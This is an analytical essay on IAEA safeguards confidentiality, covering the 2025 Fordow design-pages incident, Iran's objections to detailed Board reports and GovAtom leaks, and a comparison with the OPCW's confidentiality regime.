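The United States' Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, excludes IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance" and to locations and information associated with them. The American government decides which activities qualify, and it may also use managed access to protect them.

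This exclusion is possible because the United States is a nuclear-weapon state. When the Board approved the model, it let each nuclear-weapon state choose which measures to accept. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement that wants an Additional Protocol must accept them all. The exclusion also does relatively little harm to the IAEA's work, since nobody expects the agency to certify that the United States has no nuclear weapons programme. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, the same exclusion would make that assurance impossible, because a weapons programme clearly has national security significance and would fall under the exclusion.

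The closest equivalent for other states is the arrangement for withdrawing submarine fuel from safeguards. The IAEA gets no classified knowledge of the military activity, but the state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material.

### The Fordow pages

A small incident in Iran tested two of these arrangements, the handling of design information on the state's premises and the right to object to inspectors. On 14 May 2025, inspectors at Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain, used some pages of the plant's design information questionnaire. They should have returned the pages to the IAEA's working place at Fordow afterwards, but they took them to Vienna.

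Grossi described the incident in a report to the Board that September, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). According to the report, the agency returned the pages to the Iranian authorities on 26 May, at the earliest opportunity after noticing the mistake, and wrote to Iran the next day to express regret. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities 18 days after the return, and Fordow was among the plants damaged. On 14 August, Iran wrote that the inspectors' actions "constitute a breach of certain provisions" of its safeguards agreement, and objected to the continued designation of the two people involved.

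The IAEA accepts that its inspectors made a mistake but denies that they broke confidentiality. In its view, confidentiality is breached only if someone without authority sees the information, and the pages had just moved from one IAEA office to another. The pages described part of the plant's interior, but the agency judged that they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. It considers the removal of two experienced inspectors unjustified.

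Iran's objection, as the IAEA quotes it, is broader, concerning the safeguards agreement as a whole without identifying specific provisions. The most plausible candidate is the provision corresponding to paragraph 8. If Iran had asked for the pages to stay at Fordow, taking them away defeated the purpose of the request, whatever was on them and whoever read them. A state chooses on-premises examination because it does not want to rely on the security of the IAEA's headquarters, so hearing that the papers were safe there does little to reassure it.

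Each side could therefore be right about the rule it had in mind. The inspectors may have broken a rule about where the pages belonged without disclosing anything to an outsider. The IAEA's assurance about the contents is harder to assess, because the agency was judging its own mistake and outsiders cannot examine the pages. The agency's draft guide on sensitive information recommends keeping design questionnaires secret, and a military planner would obviously want a description of the interior of an underground plant. But the American, British and French governments had known about Fordow since at least 2009, when they announced its existence. Grossi's account does not connect the pages with the attack.

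Iran's response seems disproportionate to the offence. The pages were missing for 12 days, and Iran objected to the inspectors 80 days after the pages were returned, by which time the war had changed its relations with the agency. Still, this was closer to a proper use of the right to object than the 2023 removals, because Iran at least complained about how particular people had handled particular information. It had made a similar complaint in 2010, when its nuclear chief said it had barred two inspectors for presenting false information and for "early disclosure of official data", according to Truthdig's *Iran to Shut Out U.N. Nuke Inspectors*.

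A better procedure would probably have prevented the incident. If the pages had been numbered, and an inspector and an Iranian official had counted them at the end of each visit, someone would have noticed that pages were missing before the inspectors left.

### When protection becomes concealment

A state with nothing to hide and a state with a secret weapons programme may both ask for a sheet over the same machine. The request alone is therefore weak evidence of cheating. How weak depends on how often each kind of state would make it:

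chance of cheating, given the request = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × h)

Here p is the chance of cheating before the request, c is the chance that a cheating state would make the request, and h is the chance that an honest state would. Suppose p is 5%, and 90% of cheating states and 50% of honest states would ask for the sheet. The request then raises the chance of cheating to only about 9%. Suppose instead that 60% of cheating states and 5% of honest states would refuse both the inspection and every substitute for it. Such a refusal raises the chance of cheating to about 39%. These numbers are invented, but an honest state has much less reason to refuse every substitute than to ask for a sheet.

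INFCIRC/153 allows for "unusual circumstances" in which a state concludes that it must limit access for an extended period. The state and the IAEA must then promptly agree on how the agency can meet its responsibilities despite the limits, and the Director General must report each arrangement to the Board. The IAEA's guidance gives a natural disaster or a nuclear accident as examples, and a bombed plant surely qualifies too. If the state limits access without helping to find another way for inspectors to do their work, the limit falls outside the provision, whatever the government's motives.

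Iran's proposals after the attacks fit this provision poorly. On 14 August 2025, Iran suggested that the IAEA should request inspections of undamaged facilities case by case. Iran would report on damaged facilities within a month of the two sides finalising a new arrangement, and they would then negotiate further cooperation. Collapsed tunnels and unexploded bombs justify delaying visits to damaged plants but not restricting visits to undamaged ones, although fear of another attack might justify that. The proposals also set no date by which inspectors would enter the damaged sites.

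Grossi replied the next day that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He asked for special reports on the enriched uranium at the affected plants and for updated design information. He offered to discuss how inspectors would enter those plants, and to adapt the safeguards approach to Iran's security concerns as long as it stayed within the agreement. This would have allowed some limits on inspections to protect security, but the special reports would still have given the IAEA an account of the material before anyone had to enter a damaged building.

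The damaged sites were still closed to inspectors in August 2026. That month Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the IAEA could not inspect them until a protocol for inspections under wartime conditions was approved, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). Inspectors had by then been without access for more than 14 months, while the detection goal for highly enriched uranium is one month. A wartime protocol could be a legitimate protective measure if it included a dated inventory and a timetable for entry. If it leaves both to Iran's discretion, the IAEA cannot establish where the uranium is, even if Iran's only motive is to protect it.

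## The IAEA's duty of confidentiality and how it handles the data

A state that uses all these limits still sends its accounting reports, and usually most of its design information, to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. It then has to rely on the agency's promise of confidentiality and on the agency's security. The promise appears in the IAEA's Statute, every comprehensive safeguards agreement, the Additional Protocol and rules that the Board endorsed in 1997. It has become more detailed over time, but a state that thinks the IAEA has broken it still has few practical remedies.

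### From the Statute to paragraph 5

Article VII.F of the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, forbids the Director General and the staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their work. The ban is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so an inspector may tell a supervisor what he saw. Iran's ambassador left out that qualification when he quoted the article in a letter of complaint that the IAEA published as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021).

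The Statute's ban binds individuals, while the agency's own duty goes back to its early safeguards rules, usually cited as INFCIRC/66. The Board provisionally approved these rules on 25 February 1965, according to the IAEA's *Revision of the Agency's Safeguards System* (1965). The version extended in 1968 required the IAEA to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

Paragraph 5 of the IAEA's later template, INFCIRC/153, repeats that phrase and extends the duty of precaution to "other confidential information". INFCIRC/66 required precautions only for commercial and industrial secrets, although it already forbade staff to disclose other confidential information and, with a few exceptions, forbade the agency to publish or communicate what it learned through safeguards. The addition matters for physical protection because information such as a vault's location is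 rarely a commercial or industrial secret.

The promise to take "every precaution" sets a high standard of effort. If a hacker copied the hypothetical store's inventory, the theft alone would not prove that the IAEA had broken its promise. The state would have to identify a precaution that the agency had neglected.

Under the next, stricter clause, the IAEA may not "publish or communicate" to any state, organisation or person any information that it obtains in implementing the agreement, whether or not the information is marked confidential. If the agency gave the store's address to a foreign government without authority, it would break this rule even if the address were on a public map. It is less clear whether the IAEA would break the rule if an official secretly sold the file, because it could argue that it communicated nothing itself and had taken every precaution to prevent the sale.

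Paragraph 5 then makes an exception for the Board and for staff who need the information for their safeguards duties, "but only to the extent necessary" for the agency to do its job. This limits both who may see information and how much of it they may see. An analyst checking the store's ledger, for example, needs the batch weights but not the floor plan used to install the cameras. INFCIRC/66 had also required the Director General to authorise staff to receive secrets, a step that paragraph 5 omits.

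States gained some control over publication. INFCIRC/66 let the Board publish summarised lists of safeguarded items on its own authority, whereas paragraph 5 also requires the consent of the states directly concerned. Three states, including India, still had INFCIRC/66-type agreements at the end of 2019.

### A "stringent regime"

The Additional Protocol would give the IAEA much more information, and the governments negotiating it in 1996 and 1997 wanted a stronger promise of confidentiality in return. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, trace how this demand led to Article 15. The IAEA secretariat's first two drafts had no such article. Its third had one sentence on confidentiality, which required the agency to maintain "a stringent regime" for handling secrets. Japan objected that this provided no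 mechanism, and pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had an annex on the subject.

Several governments then proposed ways to enforce the promise. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. Spain wanted the article to spell out the agency's responsibility if it failed to keep the promise. Brazil wanted the agency and the affected state to use all available means against the people involved. South Korea proposed an independent commission of a few states to monitor the regime and check that inspectors followed the rules.

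The negotiators adopted none of these. Article 15 requires a regime "to ensure effective protection against disclosure". The regime must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of staff employment, and procedures for breaches or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. The article leaves the Board and the secretariat to decide what happens after a breach and who acts.

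The secretariat had argued that practical measures would need constant updating and therefore did not belong in a treaty. This is a good argument for computer security, since the encryption methods of 1997 are now outdated, but a weaker one for penalties and compensation, which need updating much less often.

Article 15 of the Additional Protocol applies the confidentiality regime to all the confidential information the IAEA receives, so states without an Additional Protocol also benefit. The negotiators kept this wording at the urging of Germany, Iran, the United States and others.

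### The rules of 1997

The secretariat described the regime in a February 1997 paper, GOV/2897. The Board generally endorsed the paper in March, two months before it approved the model protocol. The Board also asked for more detail. A group of experts under an Australian chairman discussed a draft on 6 November, and on 14 November the secretariat submitted a supplement, GOV/2959, which the Board adopted.

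Iran's letter summarises a central rule from the two papers. A state may ask the IAEA to classify a particular document as safeguards-confidential, and the IAEA may never declassify it without the state's consent. Iran was arguing against the agency, but it is unlikely to have invented the rule, because it cited paragraph numbers to the organisation that holds the originals.

As Iran describes the rule, a state can only ask the IAEA to classify a document. If the IAEA agrees to classify the invented store's questionnaire, the label stays on until the state agrees to remove it, even if the store has long since closed or somebody else has published the same drawings.

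Such a label restricts outsiders more than it restricts the IAEA's own work. Analysts with a need to know can still read the document, and the agency still has to report to the Board. Iran has often asked the secretariat to treat everything inspectors gather there as confidential, which has led to long disputes over the agency's reports.

According to the same letter, the papers also describe spreading information about peaceful nuclear energy as one of the IAEA's fundamental activities since it was founded. Secrecy about safeguards is therefore an exception in an organisation whose purpose is partly to share information.

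### One declaration in Vienna

Suppose the invented store exports 20 kg of uranium and the state reports the change in inventory. Many states send such reports through the State Declarations Portal, a website that the IAEA runs. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) describes in general terms what protects the agency's safeguards data. The IAEA marked its report for official use only, and a copy is on the website Arms Control Law. The Director General invited the Board to release the opening statement and summary, but the passage on information protection comes later in the report. The details in that passage are several years old, and the agency has probably changed its systems since.

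The IAEA collects its own data in addition to the state's report. At the end of 2019 the agency had 1,425 cameras in use or ready at 261 facilities, and it shared another 195 that belonged to states or regional authorities. It applies cryptographic keys to both its own cameras and the shared ones to ensure the "authenticity, security and independence" of the data. Authentication lets the IAEA detect whether somebody has altered an image, which matters when the camera belongs to the state under inspection. Encryption is a separate step that prevents people who tap the line from seeing the image.

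Many instruments send their data directly to Vienna. By the end of 2019 the IAEA was collecting 1,708 data streams remotely from 140 facilities in 30 states, and the volume had almost tripled since 2015. Of these, 775 came from surveillance systems, 559 from electronic seals and 374 from other monitors, most of which measure radiation. Remote collection saves inspectors from travelling to fetch data and lets the IAEA see quickly when an instrument is failing.

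Sending images and seal data to the IAEA the same day also changes what a thief could learn from the agency. The written report of a shipment can lag by two months, but same-day data would give the IAEA an up-to-date record of when people open the store and move the cans. This would make detection more timely, but it would also make the IAEA's network a more attractive target.

Inside the IAEA, an authorisation system controls who can open the file. In 2019 the safeguards department improved the system's support for "access attestation", in which a responsible person confirms that someone should still have access. The department was also developing an information security management system based on the ISO 27000 family of international standards. Staff took courses on classifying and handling safeguards information, and the department assigned more resources to analysing alarms for suspicious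 behaviour.

These controls matter more when more people could read a file. At the end of 2019 the department had 754 regular staff and 108 others, including consultants and 26 experts who cost the agency nothing. If each reader had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a file in a given year, which is an invented rate, the same arithmetic as for a plant's employees would put the chance of a leak at about 2% with 20 readers and about 58% with all 862. This difference shows why the need-to-know rule protects a file better than a general duty of discretion.

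Sending samples out for analysis can also take information outside the agency. In 2019 partner laboratories analysed 814 of the 918 environmental subsamples, such as material from the cloths that inspectors wipe over surfaces. A laboratory can identify the uranium on a cloth without knowing which building it came from, so the IAEA can limit what it passes on, although the analysts in Vienna who interpret the result need the location.

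Neither paragraph 5 nor Article 15 sets a date by which the IAEA must delete a declaration. The agency has good reason to keep old ones, because an inspector who finds unexpected uranium particles will want to compare them with what the state reported years earlier. In 2019 the IAEA finished digitising the archived reports of its nuclear material laboratory to make past results easier to find. However, some old files, such as floor plans, also remain useful to a thief.

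The IAEA's confidentiality obligation under paragraph 5 of a safeguards agreement could end while the agency still holds the state's data. An agreement based on INFCIRC/153 lasts only while the state is a party to the NPT, and the template does not specify whether paragraph 5 survives a withdrawal. The staff's duty under the Statute would continue because it does not depend on the agreement.

Outsiders cannot tell from the 2019 report how well these measures work. The safeguards department opened 89 internal reports on problems that year, but that figure combines security, quality and safety events. The department also introduced a trial indicator of information security but did not publish its value. The IAEA has good reason to hide the details of a weakness, but it could disclose the yearly number of security incidents without helping an attacker much.

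### Staff who leave, and staff who leak

When an analyst who worked on the store's file leaves the IAEA, she must confirm that she has no confidential safeguards documents. She also undertakes never to pass on confidential information she learned there, such as the layout of the store, or to use it for private advantage or publication. Under Staff Regulation 1.06, these obligations continue after her employment ends.

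The IAEA can discipline or dismiss serving employees, but that threat does little to deter people who have already left. During the negotiations on Article 15, Brazil raised the difficulty of prosecuting former inspectors and used it to argue for giving the agency less information. The secretariat was considering penalty clauses like those for chemical weapons inspectors.

Immunity makes prosecution harder still. Under paragraph 10 of INFCIRC/153, the state must grant the IAEA and its staff the privileges and immunities they need to work effectively. For states that have joined the agency's separate agreement on privileges and immunities, the terms of that agreement apply. The agreement shields officials from legal process over their official acts and the agency from lawsuits, unless the agency waives the protection. A prosecutor might first have to argue that selling a secret, which is hardly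 an official act, falls outside this protection.

Safeguards could not work unless inspectors had some immunity. Collecting what they know about a country's nuclear plants would count as espionage if others did it, and a government that could arrest inspectors for this knowledge could stop any inspection it disliked. However, the same immunity may protect a careless official as well as a wrongly accused one.

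A state that blames the IAEA for a leak can ask for consultations, take the question to the Board or demand arbitration. In arbitration, each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third as chairman. If a side fails to name its arbitrator within 30 days, the other side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. Any two of the three arbitrators can decide the case, and their decision binds both sides.

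This remedy is strong in principle but would be hard to use. The state would have to show that the secret came from the IAEA, although the state's own ministry, the operator and several contractors may have held the same document. The best evidence would be in the IAEA's access records. The state would also have to reveal something about the secret to show why its disclosure mattered.

Compensation is uncertain too. Under paragraph 17, claims for damage are settled according to international law, but the paragraph excludes damage "arising out of a nuclear incident". If saboteurs used a leaked drawing to release radioactive material from a reactor, which physical protection is meant to prevent, the state's claim for the contamination would probably fall outside paragraph 17. Paragraph 16 also requires the state to extend to the IAEA and its officials any protection against liability for nuclear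 damage that its own nationals have.

### Who may inspect the IAEA?

The agency's advice to others is more demanding. The IAEA's draft guide on sensitive information, NST070, recommends that a plant entrusting such information to a third party make sure the third party runs an information security management system. The plant or the national authorities should also be able to inspect security at the third party's premises regularly, under the terms of their legal agreement. If the invented store hired a company to maintain its accounting software, for example, officials should be able to visit the company's office. The same accounts go to the IAEA in Vienna, but the safeguards template gives the state no right to visit the agency's server rooms.

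The guide probably does not apply to the IAEA in this role. It addresses "any other entities" with legitimate access to sensitive information, which, read literally, would include the agency. But its passages on third parties concern vendors, contractors and similar bodies working under contracts or licences, and the store's operator has no such contract with the IAEA. The draft recommends an agreement before any information is shared with international organisations, but a state could not enforce this advice against the agency.

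Giving every state a right of inspection would also create a new danger, because more than 180 governments could study the locks, alarms and computer systems that protect their rivals' files. An outside auditor whom the Board trusted could instead examine these systems and give states a summary. The 2019 report mentions ISO standards in its passage on information protection, but it does not mention outside certification. In 2021, Iran made a more modest request for a briefing on how the IAEA protects its information and a visit by an Iranian delegation.

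### The chemical weapons model

Iran also proposed that the IAEA consider setting up a Confidentiality Commission, citing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) as a model. The OPCW verifies that states have given up chemical weapons, and its inspectors enter private chemical plants as well as military sites. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its rules bind the organisation and its member states as treaty law.

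Under the annex, information is confidential if the state that provides it designates it so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could cause damage. In a handbook for national officials, the OPCW (2008) recognises the state's "ultimate authority" over the classification level and delivery method of its submissions. The annex also requires staff to store information, as far as verification allows, in a form that does not directly identify the facility, so that someone who stole a file would need a second one to identify the plant.

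| | IAEA safeguards | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives declarations | The secretariat; the Board gets specific information where necessary | The secretariat, which routinely passes them to member states |
| The state's say over individual readers | It accepts or refuses inspectors | It also gets 30 days' notice before other staff receive clearance for its secrets |
| Staff secrecy after employment | No time limit | No time limit, plus a personal secrecy agreement that lasts five years |
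| Liability of the organisation | Claims under international law, except for nuclear incidents | None for breaches by its staff |
| Disputes between a state and the organisation | Binding arbitration | Mediation, then a report that does not bind either side |

The OPCW needs elaborate rules partly because its member states routinely receive one another's declarations, so a leak can come from any of their governments as well as from the secretariat. The annex therefore requires each state to protect what it receives and to explain, on request, how it does so. The IAEA's arrangements give far fewer people access to the original declarations, which does more for physical protection than a good procedure for investigating leaks.

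The OPCW's procedure for investigating breaches is much clearer than anything in Article 15. Its confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2006) requires the Director-General to investigate whenever a member state alleges a breach. If the investigation takes more than three months, he should report on progress and explain the delay. The state receives the full report, and other states can ask for a version without the confidential details.

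The OPCW's 2006 policy also distinguishes a *breach* from a *violation*, which would have helped after the Fordow incident. A breach is an unauthorised disclosure, whatever its intention or consequences. A violation is a failure to follow the handling rules that creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if nobody outside sees anything. The IAEA answered Iran's complaint about the missing pages by arguing that no unauthorised person had read them. Under the OPCW's policy, that answer would address only whether there had been a breach, and an investigator would still have to decide whether taking the pages to Vienna had created a clear risk of disclosure.

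The OPCW's Director-General may also be able to withhold financial entitlements from former staff, including some connected with the organisation's provident fund, a savings scheme for employees. He may waive immunity after a serious breach if the investigation has established who was responsible and the breach has caused damage. Under the policy, a member state with jurisdiction is then expected to bring proceedings. If the suspect lives in a country that is not party to the convention, the organisation can only encourage that country to act.

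The OPCW commission that Iran admires has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. It first met in September 1997, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997). The commission first tries to mediate a dispute, normally through a committee with one member from each region. If mediation fails, it reports on the facts and recommends further action. It can impose a binding decision only in a dispute between two states that have both agreed to this.

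Iran would therefore gain less than its proposal suggests. Its safeguards agreement already provides for binding arbitration, while the OPCW's commission does not offer binding arbitration against the OPCW itself. Iran also wants the new body to monitor how the IAEA protects confidentiality, but at the OPCW an internal oversight office audits the confidentiality system. South Korea's 1996 proposal was closer to what Iran wants.

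A commission could still be useful for establishing facts independently. After Fordow, Iran had no neutral body to turn to before going to the Board or an arbitral tribunal. A few commissioners with suitable clearance could have read the pages, questioned the inspectors and reported within weeks. More people would then know the secret, but a small panel would add little risk if it read the documents on the premises.

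The greater danger is that a state wanting to keep inspectors out could file a complaint and refuse access until the commission ruled. Paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153 already guards against this tactic in other disputes by letting the Board demand urgent action from a state even while a dispute procedure is under way. A nuclear confidentiality commission would need the same rule, so that inspections continued while it investigated.

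## What the IAEA may tell its Board and the public

Inspections would achieve little if the IAEA kept every result to itself, because neither its inspectors nor its Director General can penalise a state. Suppose inspectors count the cans at the hypothetical store and find only 50 kg of the 100 kg of uranium that the state has declared. The missing 50 kg contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity. Only the Board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The secretariat therefore has to tell the Board which state is involved, how much uranium is missing, how enriched it is and how the state explains the loss, but the Board does not need the store's floor plan.

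### Four audiences

Safeguards information can reach four audiences, each larger than the last, and INFCIRC/153 has different rules for them.

| Audience | What INFCIRC/153 allows | Practice with reports on Iran |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA staff | What their safeguards duties require | Inspectors and analysts use the original data |
| The Board (35 states) | Specific information, to the extent necessary | A detailed report before each quarterly meeting |
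| All member states | No separate permission | The same report, on a restricted website |
| The public | Summaries, if the Board so decides and the state agrees | Often the whole report, about a week later |

Most of the IAEA's member states are outside the Board at any one time, and paragraph 5 makes no exception for them.

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute requires the Board to report a state's non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Members are therefore entitled to learn of the finding, but they may not be entitled to see every figure behind it.

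### Iran's argument

Iran has complained about the IAEA's reports since at least September 2005, when it asked the Director General to consider "the potential threat of armed attacks" on its plants. It set out its case most fully in the letter of February 2021 that the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/954. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The IAEA may give the Board specific information only "to the extent necessary" for the agency's safeguards responsibilities.
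2. It may publish only summarised information, and only if the state concerned agrees.
3. Its reports on Iran go far beyond a summary, giving amounts of material in grams and details of how plants are built and run.
4. More than 1,000 people can open these reports on a website for member states, and the Board later publishes them without Iran's consent.
5. The IAEA and its Board are therefore breaking Iran's safeguards agreement.

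The first premise is close to the wording of the agreement, but it leaves open how much information is necessary. That depends on what the Board has to decide. If the Board has to judge whether the IAEA can rule out diversion, it needs to know what inspectors could and could not check. Iran treats that wording as a limit on detail but proposes no test for when a report exceeds it.

The text favours Iran more clearly on publication. If the IAEA needs a state's consent to publish even a summary, it is hard to see how the Board could publish a fuller account without it. Iran's letter also quotes the subsidiary arrangements, the technical annex to its agreement, which let the IAEA publish "the amounts and types of nuclear material", expressed in effective kilograms, which combine weight and enrichment, and a list of the facilities that contain safeguarded material.

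A total in effective kilograms would not show how much uranium a state has or how enriched it is. The IAEA estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% and 184.1 kg enriched to as much as 20%. Taking those percentages as exact, the two stocks come to about 166 effective kilograms. A reader who saw only that total could not tell whether Iran had about 460 kg at 60%, which would be 11 significant quantities, or about 4,150 kg at 20%, which would be 33. A single total might be enough for a public summary, but the Board could not use it to assess the danger.

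The objection to reporting weights to the gram is weaker on security grounds. A thief gains almost nothing from learning that a national stock is 440.9 kg rather than about 440 kg. Construction details and locations are much more useful to an attacker, and rounding the weights in a report would not make them any less useful.

### Why the Board wants detail

On 20 November 2025, the Board passed a resolution asking the Director General to report on Iran's centrifuges and the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of its uranium. The IAEA released the resolution the same day. In one recital, the Board said it needs "objective, technical information" to consider the matter. According to L'Orient Today's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding answers and access from Iran*, the resolution's main purpose was to renew and adjust the agency's mandate to report.

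The draft guide NST070 recommends keeping location, quantity and chemical form secret. The Board still asked for these details, and asked the Director General to send the same reports to the Security Council. Iran can reasonably object that governments hostile to it are helping to decide how much information they receive. But the Board cannot decide what to do about a stockpile without knowing its size and enrichment.

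An exchange in 2004 shows why summaries tend to be insufficient. The Director General had reported that military organisations owned "most of the workshops" making centrifuge parts in Iran. Iran replied that only three of the ten workshops belonged to the defence industry. The IAEA's *Secretariat response to Comments and Explanatory notes provided by Iran* (2004) cited newer information from Iran showing 13 workshops, seven of them on defence-industry sites. Ownership and location are not quite the same, so the reply did not fully settle the point, but nobody could have argued about it without the numbers.

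Detail can also protect the accused state. Russia and China have opposed recent resolutions against Iran, and they can challenge the secretariat's reasoning only if they can see it. Iran uses the detail too. In 2004 it complained that the Director General's report had left things out. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that on 3 June 2025 Iran sent a rebuttal of a report dated three days earlier and asked the agency to circulate the rebuttal to all member states. This suggests that Iran objects less to detail than to losing control over which details come out. Sending the rebuttal did not waive Iran's right to confidentiality, since a government has to answer accusations that are already in the newspapers.

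### Replies to Iran

The IAEA circulated Iran's 2021 letter without comment and does not appear to have published an answer to the letter's legal argument. Officials and governments have mostly responded to other parts of the complaint.

Grossi agrees that leaks are a problem. On a visit to Tehran in 2023, he said he was frustrated when confidential reports on Iran reached the press before their official release, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Frustrated at Iran Reports Being Leaked*. France, Germany, Britain and the United States defend the quality of the reports. Their joint statement to the September Board, published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), praised the agency's "professional, independent, and impartial work". The European Union thanked the IAEA for a technical briefing in the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)*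 (2026). Iran objects to such briefings as well, because it considers some of their detail unnecessary.

None of these statements deals with paragraph 5. The best legal defence of the present system is probably that it is an old practice. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* reports that Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's ambassador at the time, acknowledged that the IAEA had long distributed very detailed safeguards reports among its members. Consistent practice can help show what a treaty means, but only if the parties accepted it. Iran has objected for two decades, so the defence is weaker for Iran than for states that never objected.

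Gharibabadi promised legal action in December 2020. The letter that followed two months later contains 13 proposals, including that reports be less detailed, marked "confidential" and published only with Iran's consent. It contains no request for arbitration, which would have tested the argument.

### GovAtom

The website in Iran's complaint is GovAtom, where the IAEA posts Board documents. *GovAtom*, the agency's own description of the service, by Jensby, Chong Mejia de Requat and Glass, lists three groups who may register: Board members, staff of every member state's permanent mission, and individuals in the national authorities responsible for nuclear matters. A new user needs a form signed and stamped by the mission. When users leave their posts, somebody should complete another form to remove them.

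Iran says that more than 1,000 people have access, including some who have left their missions but still have active accounts. The figure is plausible given who may register. The claim about former mission staff is harder to check, but a system that relies on missions to report departures will probably miss some. The IAEA could easily fix this by closing every account after a year unless the mission renews it.

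A more drastic remedy would be to send the reports only to members of the Board, as Iran also proposes. The same arithmetic as for the IAEA's own staff shows why that might help. For *n* readers who each independently have a chance *r* of leaking a report:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With an invented rate of 0.1% per report, the results are:

| Readers | Chance that a report leaks |
|---|---|
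| 35 (one for each Board member) | 3% |
| 175 (five for each Board member) | 16% |
| 1,000 (roughly Iran's figure for GovAtom) | 63% |

On these assumptions, limiting distribution to one reader per Board member would cut the risk by a factor of about 18. Allowing five readers per delegation, which is more realistic, would cut it by a factor of four.

Real readers do not act independently. Diplomats in the same mission follow the same instructions, so any of them might leak a report their government wants in the press, and all of them may keep quiet if it forbids leaks. A stolen password could expose every report on the site at once. Some reports are also much more newsworthy than others, and every reader is more tempted to leak those.

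The pattern of leaks suggests that a few people pass on the reports deliberately and regularly, rather than many readers each leaking occasionally. The reports dated 3 September 2025, 27 February 2026, 4 June 2026 and 13 November 2026 all reached journalists on the day of issue. If 1,000 independent readers each had a 0.1% chance of leaking a given report, the probability that all four would leak would be about 16%, and lower if each had to leak on the day of issue.

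If only a few people leak the reports, whether they receive them matters more than how many others do. Iran blames the United States and Europe for the leaks. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, called the repeated leaks a "structural and intentional flaw" resulting from Western pressure, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). The published accounts do not identify the leakers. But if Baghaei is right, limiting distribution to the Board would not stop the leaks, because the United States, Britain, France and Germany submit resolutions there and would still receive the reports.

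Russia's ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, had similar doubts after a leak in December 2020. A report based on an Iranian letter of 2 December about new centrifuges at the underground Natanz plant was in the press two days later. Gharibabadi complained that the press had the report before Board members could find it themselves, and called for changes to GovAtom. Press TV's *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020) quotes Ulyanov's response: "Good idea but will it help?"

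The IAEA could give each user a slightly different copy to help trace any leaked page to its source. This might deter a diplomat acting alone, but it would do little to stop one who leaks on instructions, since the IAEA can discipline its own staff but not a member state's ambassador.

### Publication within days

The Director General's report of 3 September 2025 is a typical example. The IAEA marked it "For official use only", and reporters had it that day, according to Iran International's *IAEA sounds alarm on Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium stockpile* (2025). The Board released the full text for anyone to download eight days later, after its members had had time to read and discuss it.

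The report of 27 February 2026 was public after five days and that of 4 June after six. This practice predates the war, as Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, recorded that a quarterly report on Iran was released in 2020, 12 days after its date. Under the IAEA's *Official information on access and services*, the agency's ordinary records open to the public after 20 years, or earlier with the Director General's approval. A letter about a store could therefore stay closed for 20 years even if a Board report describing the same store became public within a week.

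The Board's own publication of the reports weakens the complaint about leaks. A journalist who obtains a leaked report sees it about a week before its official release and usually publishes only extracts, whereas the official release puts the whole text online permanently. Making GovAtom completely secure would therefore make little difference to what the public eventually learns, unless the Board also stopped publishing. IRNA (2021), Iran's state news agency, quoted a spokesman for the country's atomic energy organisation as saying that the release of its confidential information had become routine. He also wanted the reports to be less detailed, which would limit what both leaks and official publication reveal.

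The harm from publication depends on what is published. The September 2025 report is mostly a chronology and extracts from correspondence. Iran regards its letters to the IAEA as confidential, but most of these extracts concern negotiations over inspections and would be of little use to a thief. The report mentions the Fordow pages but does not reproduce them.

The February 2026 report is more sensitive. It breaks down the stockpile by enrichment, lists all 22 declared facilities by city, and describes regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan that had held highly enriched uranium. The list is largely the sort of information that Iran's subsidiary arrangements allow the IAEA to publish. The tunnel passage is different because it links the uranium to a particular entrance. *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (Reuters, carried by Cyprus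 Mail, 2026) says this was the first time the agency had confirmed that uranium enriched to 20% and 60% had been there.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) does not connect the report with the attack, and there are good reasons to doubt it contributed. Diplomats had already told the press about the tunnels, and President Trump had massed forces in the region before the report appeared. The IAEA's chronology of the damage lists Natanz, Bushehr and Khondab, but not the tunnels. Still, the agency could not have known on 27 February that the passage would make no difference. Official confirmation is also of some use to an attacker who previously had only the word of anonymous diplomats.

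The IAEA needed to tell the Board about the vehicle traffic at the entrance, because it could mean that somebody was removing the uranium, but this did not require telling everyone else. The Board could have released the stockpile figures, the length of time inspectors had gone without access and the conclusion that they could not verify the material, while withholding the paragraph on the tunnels.

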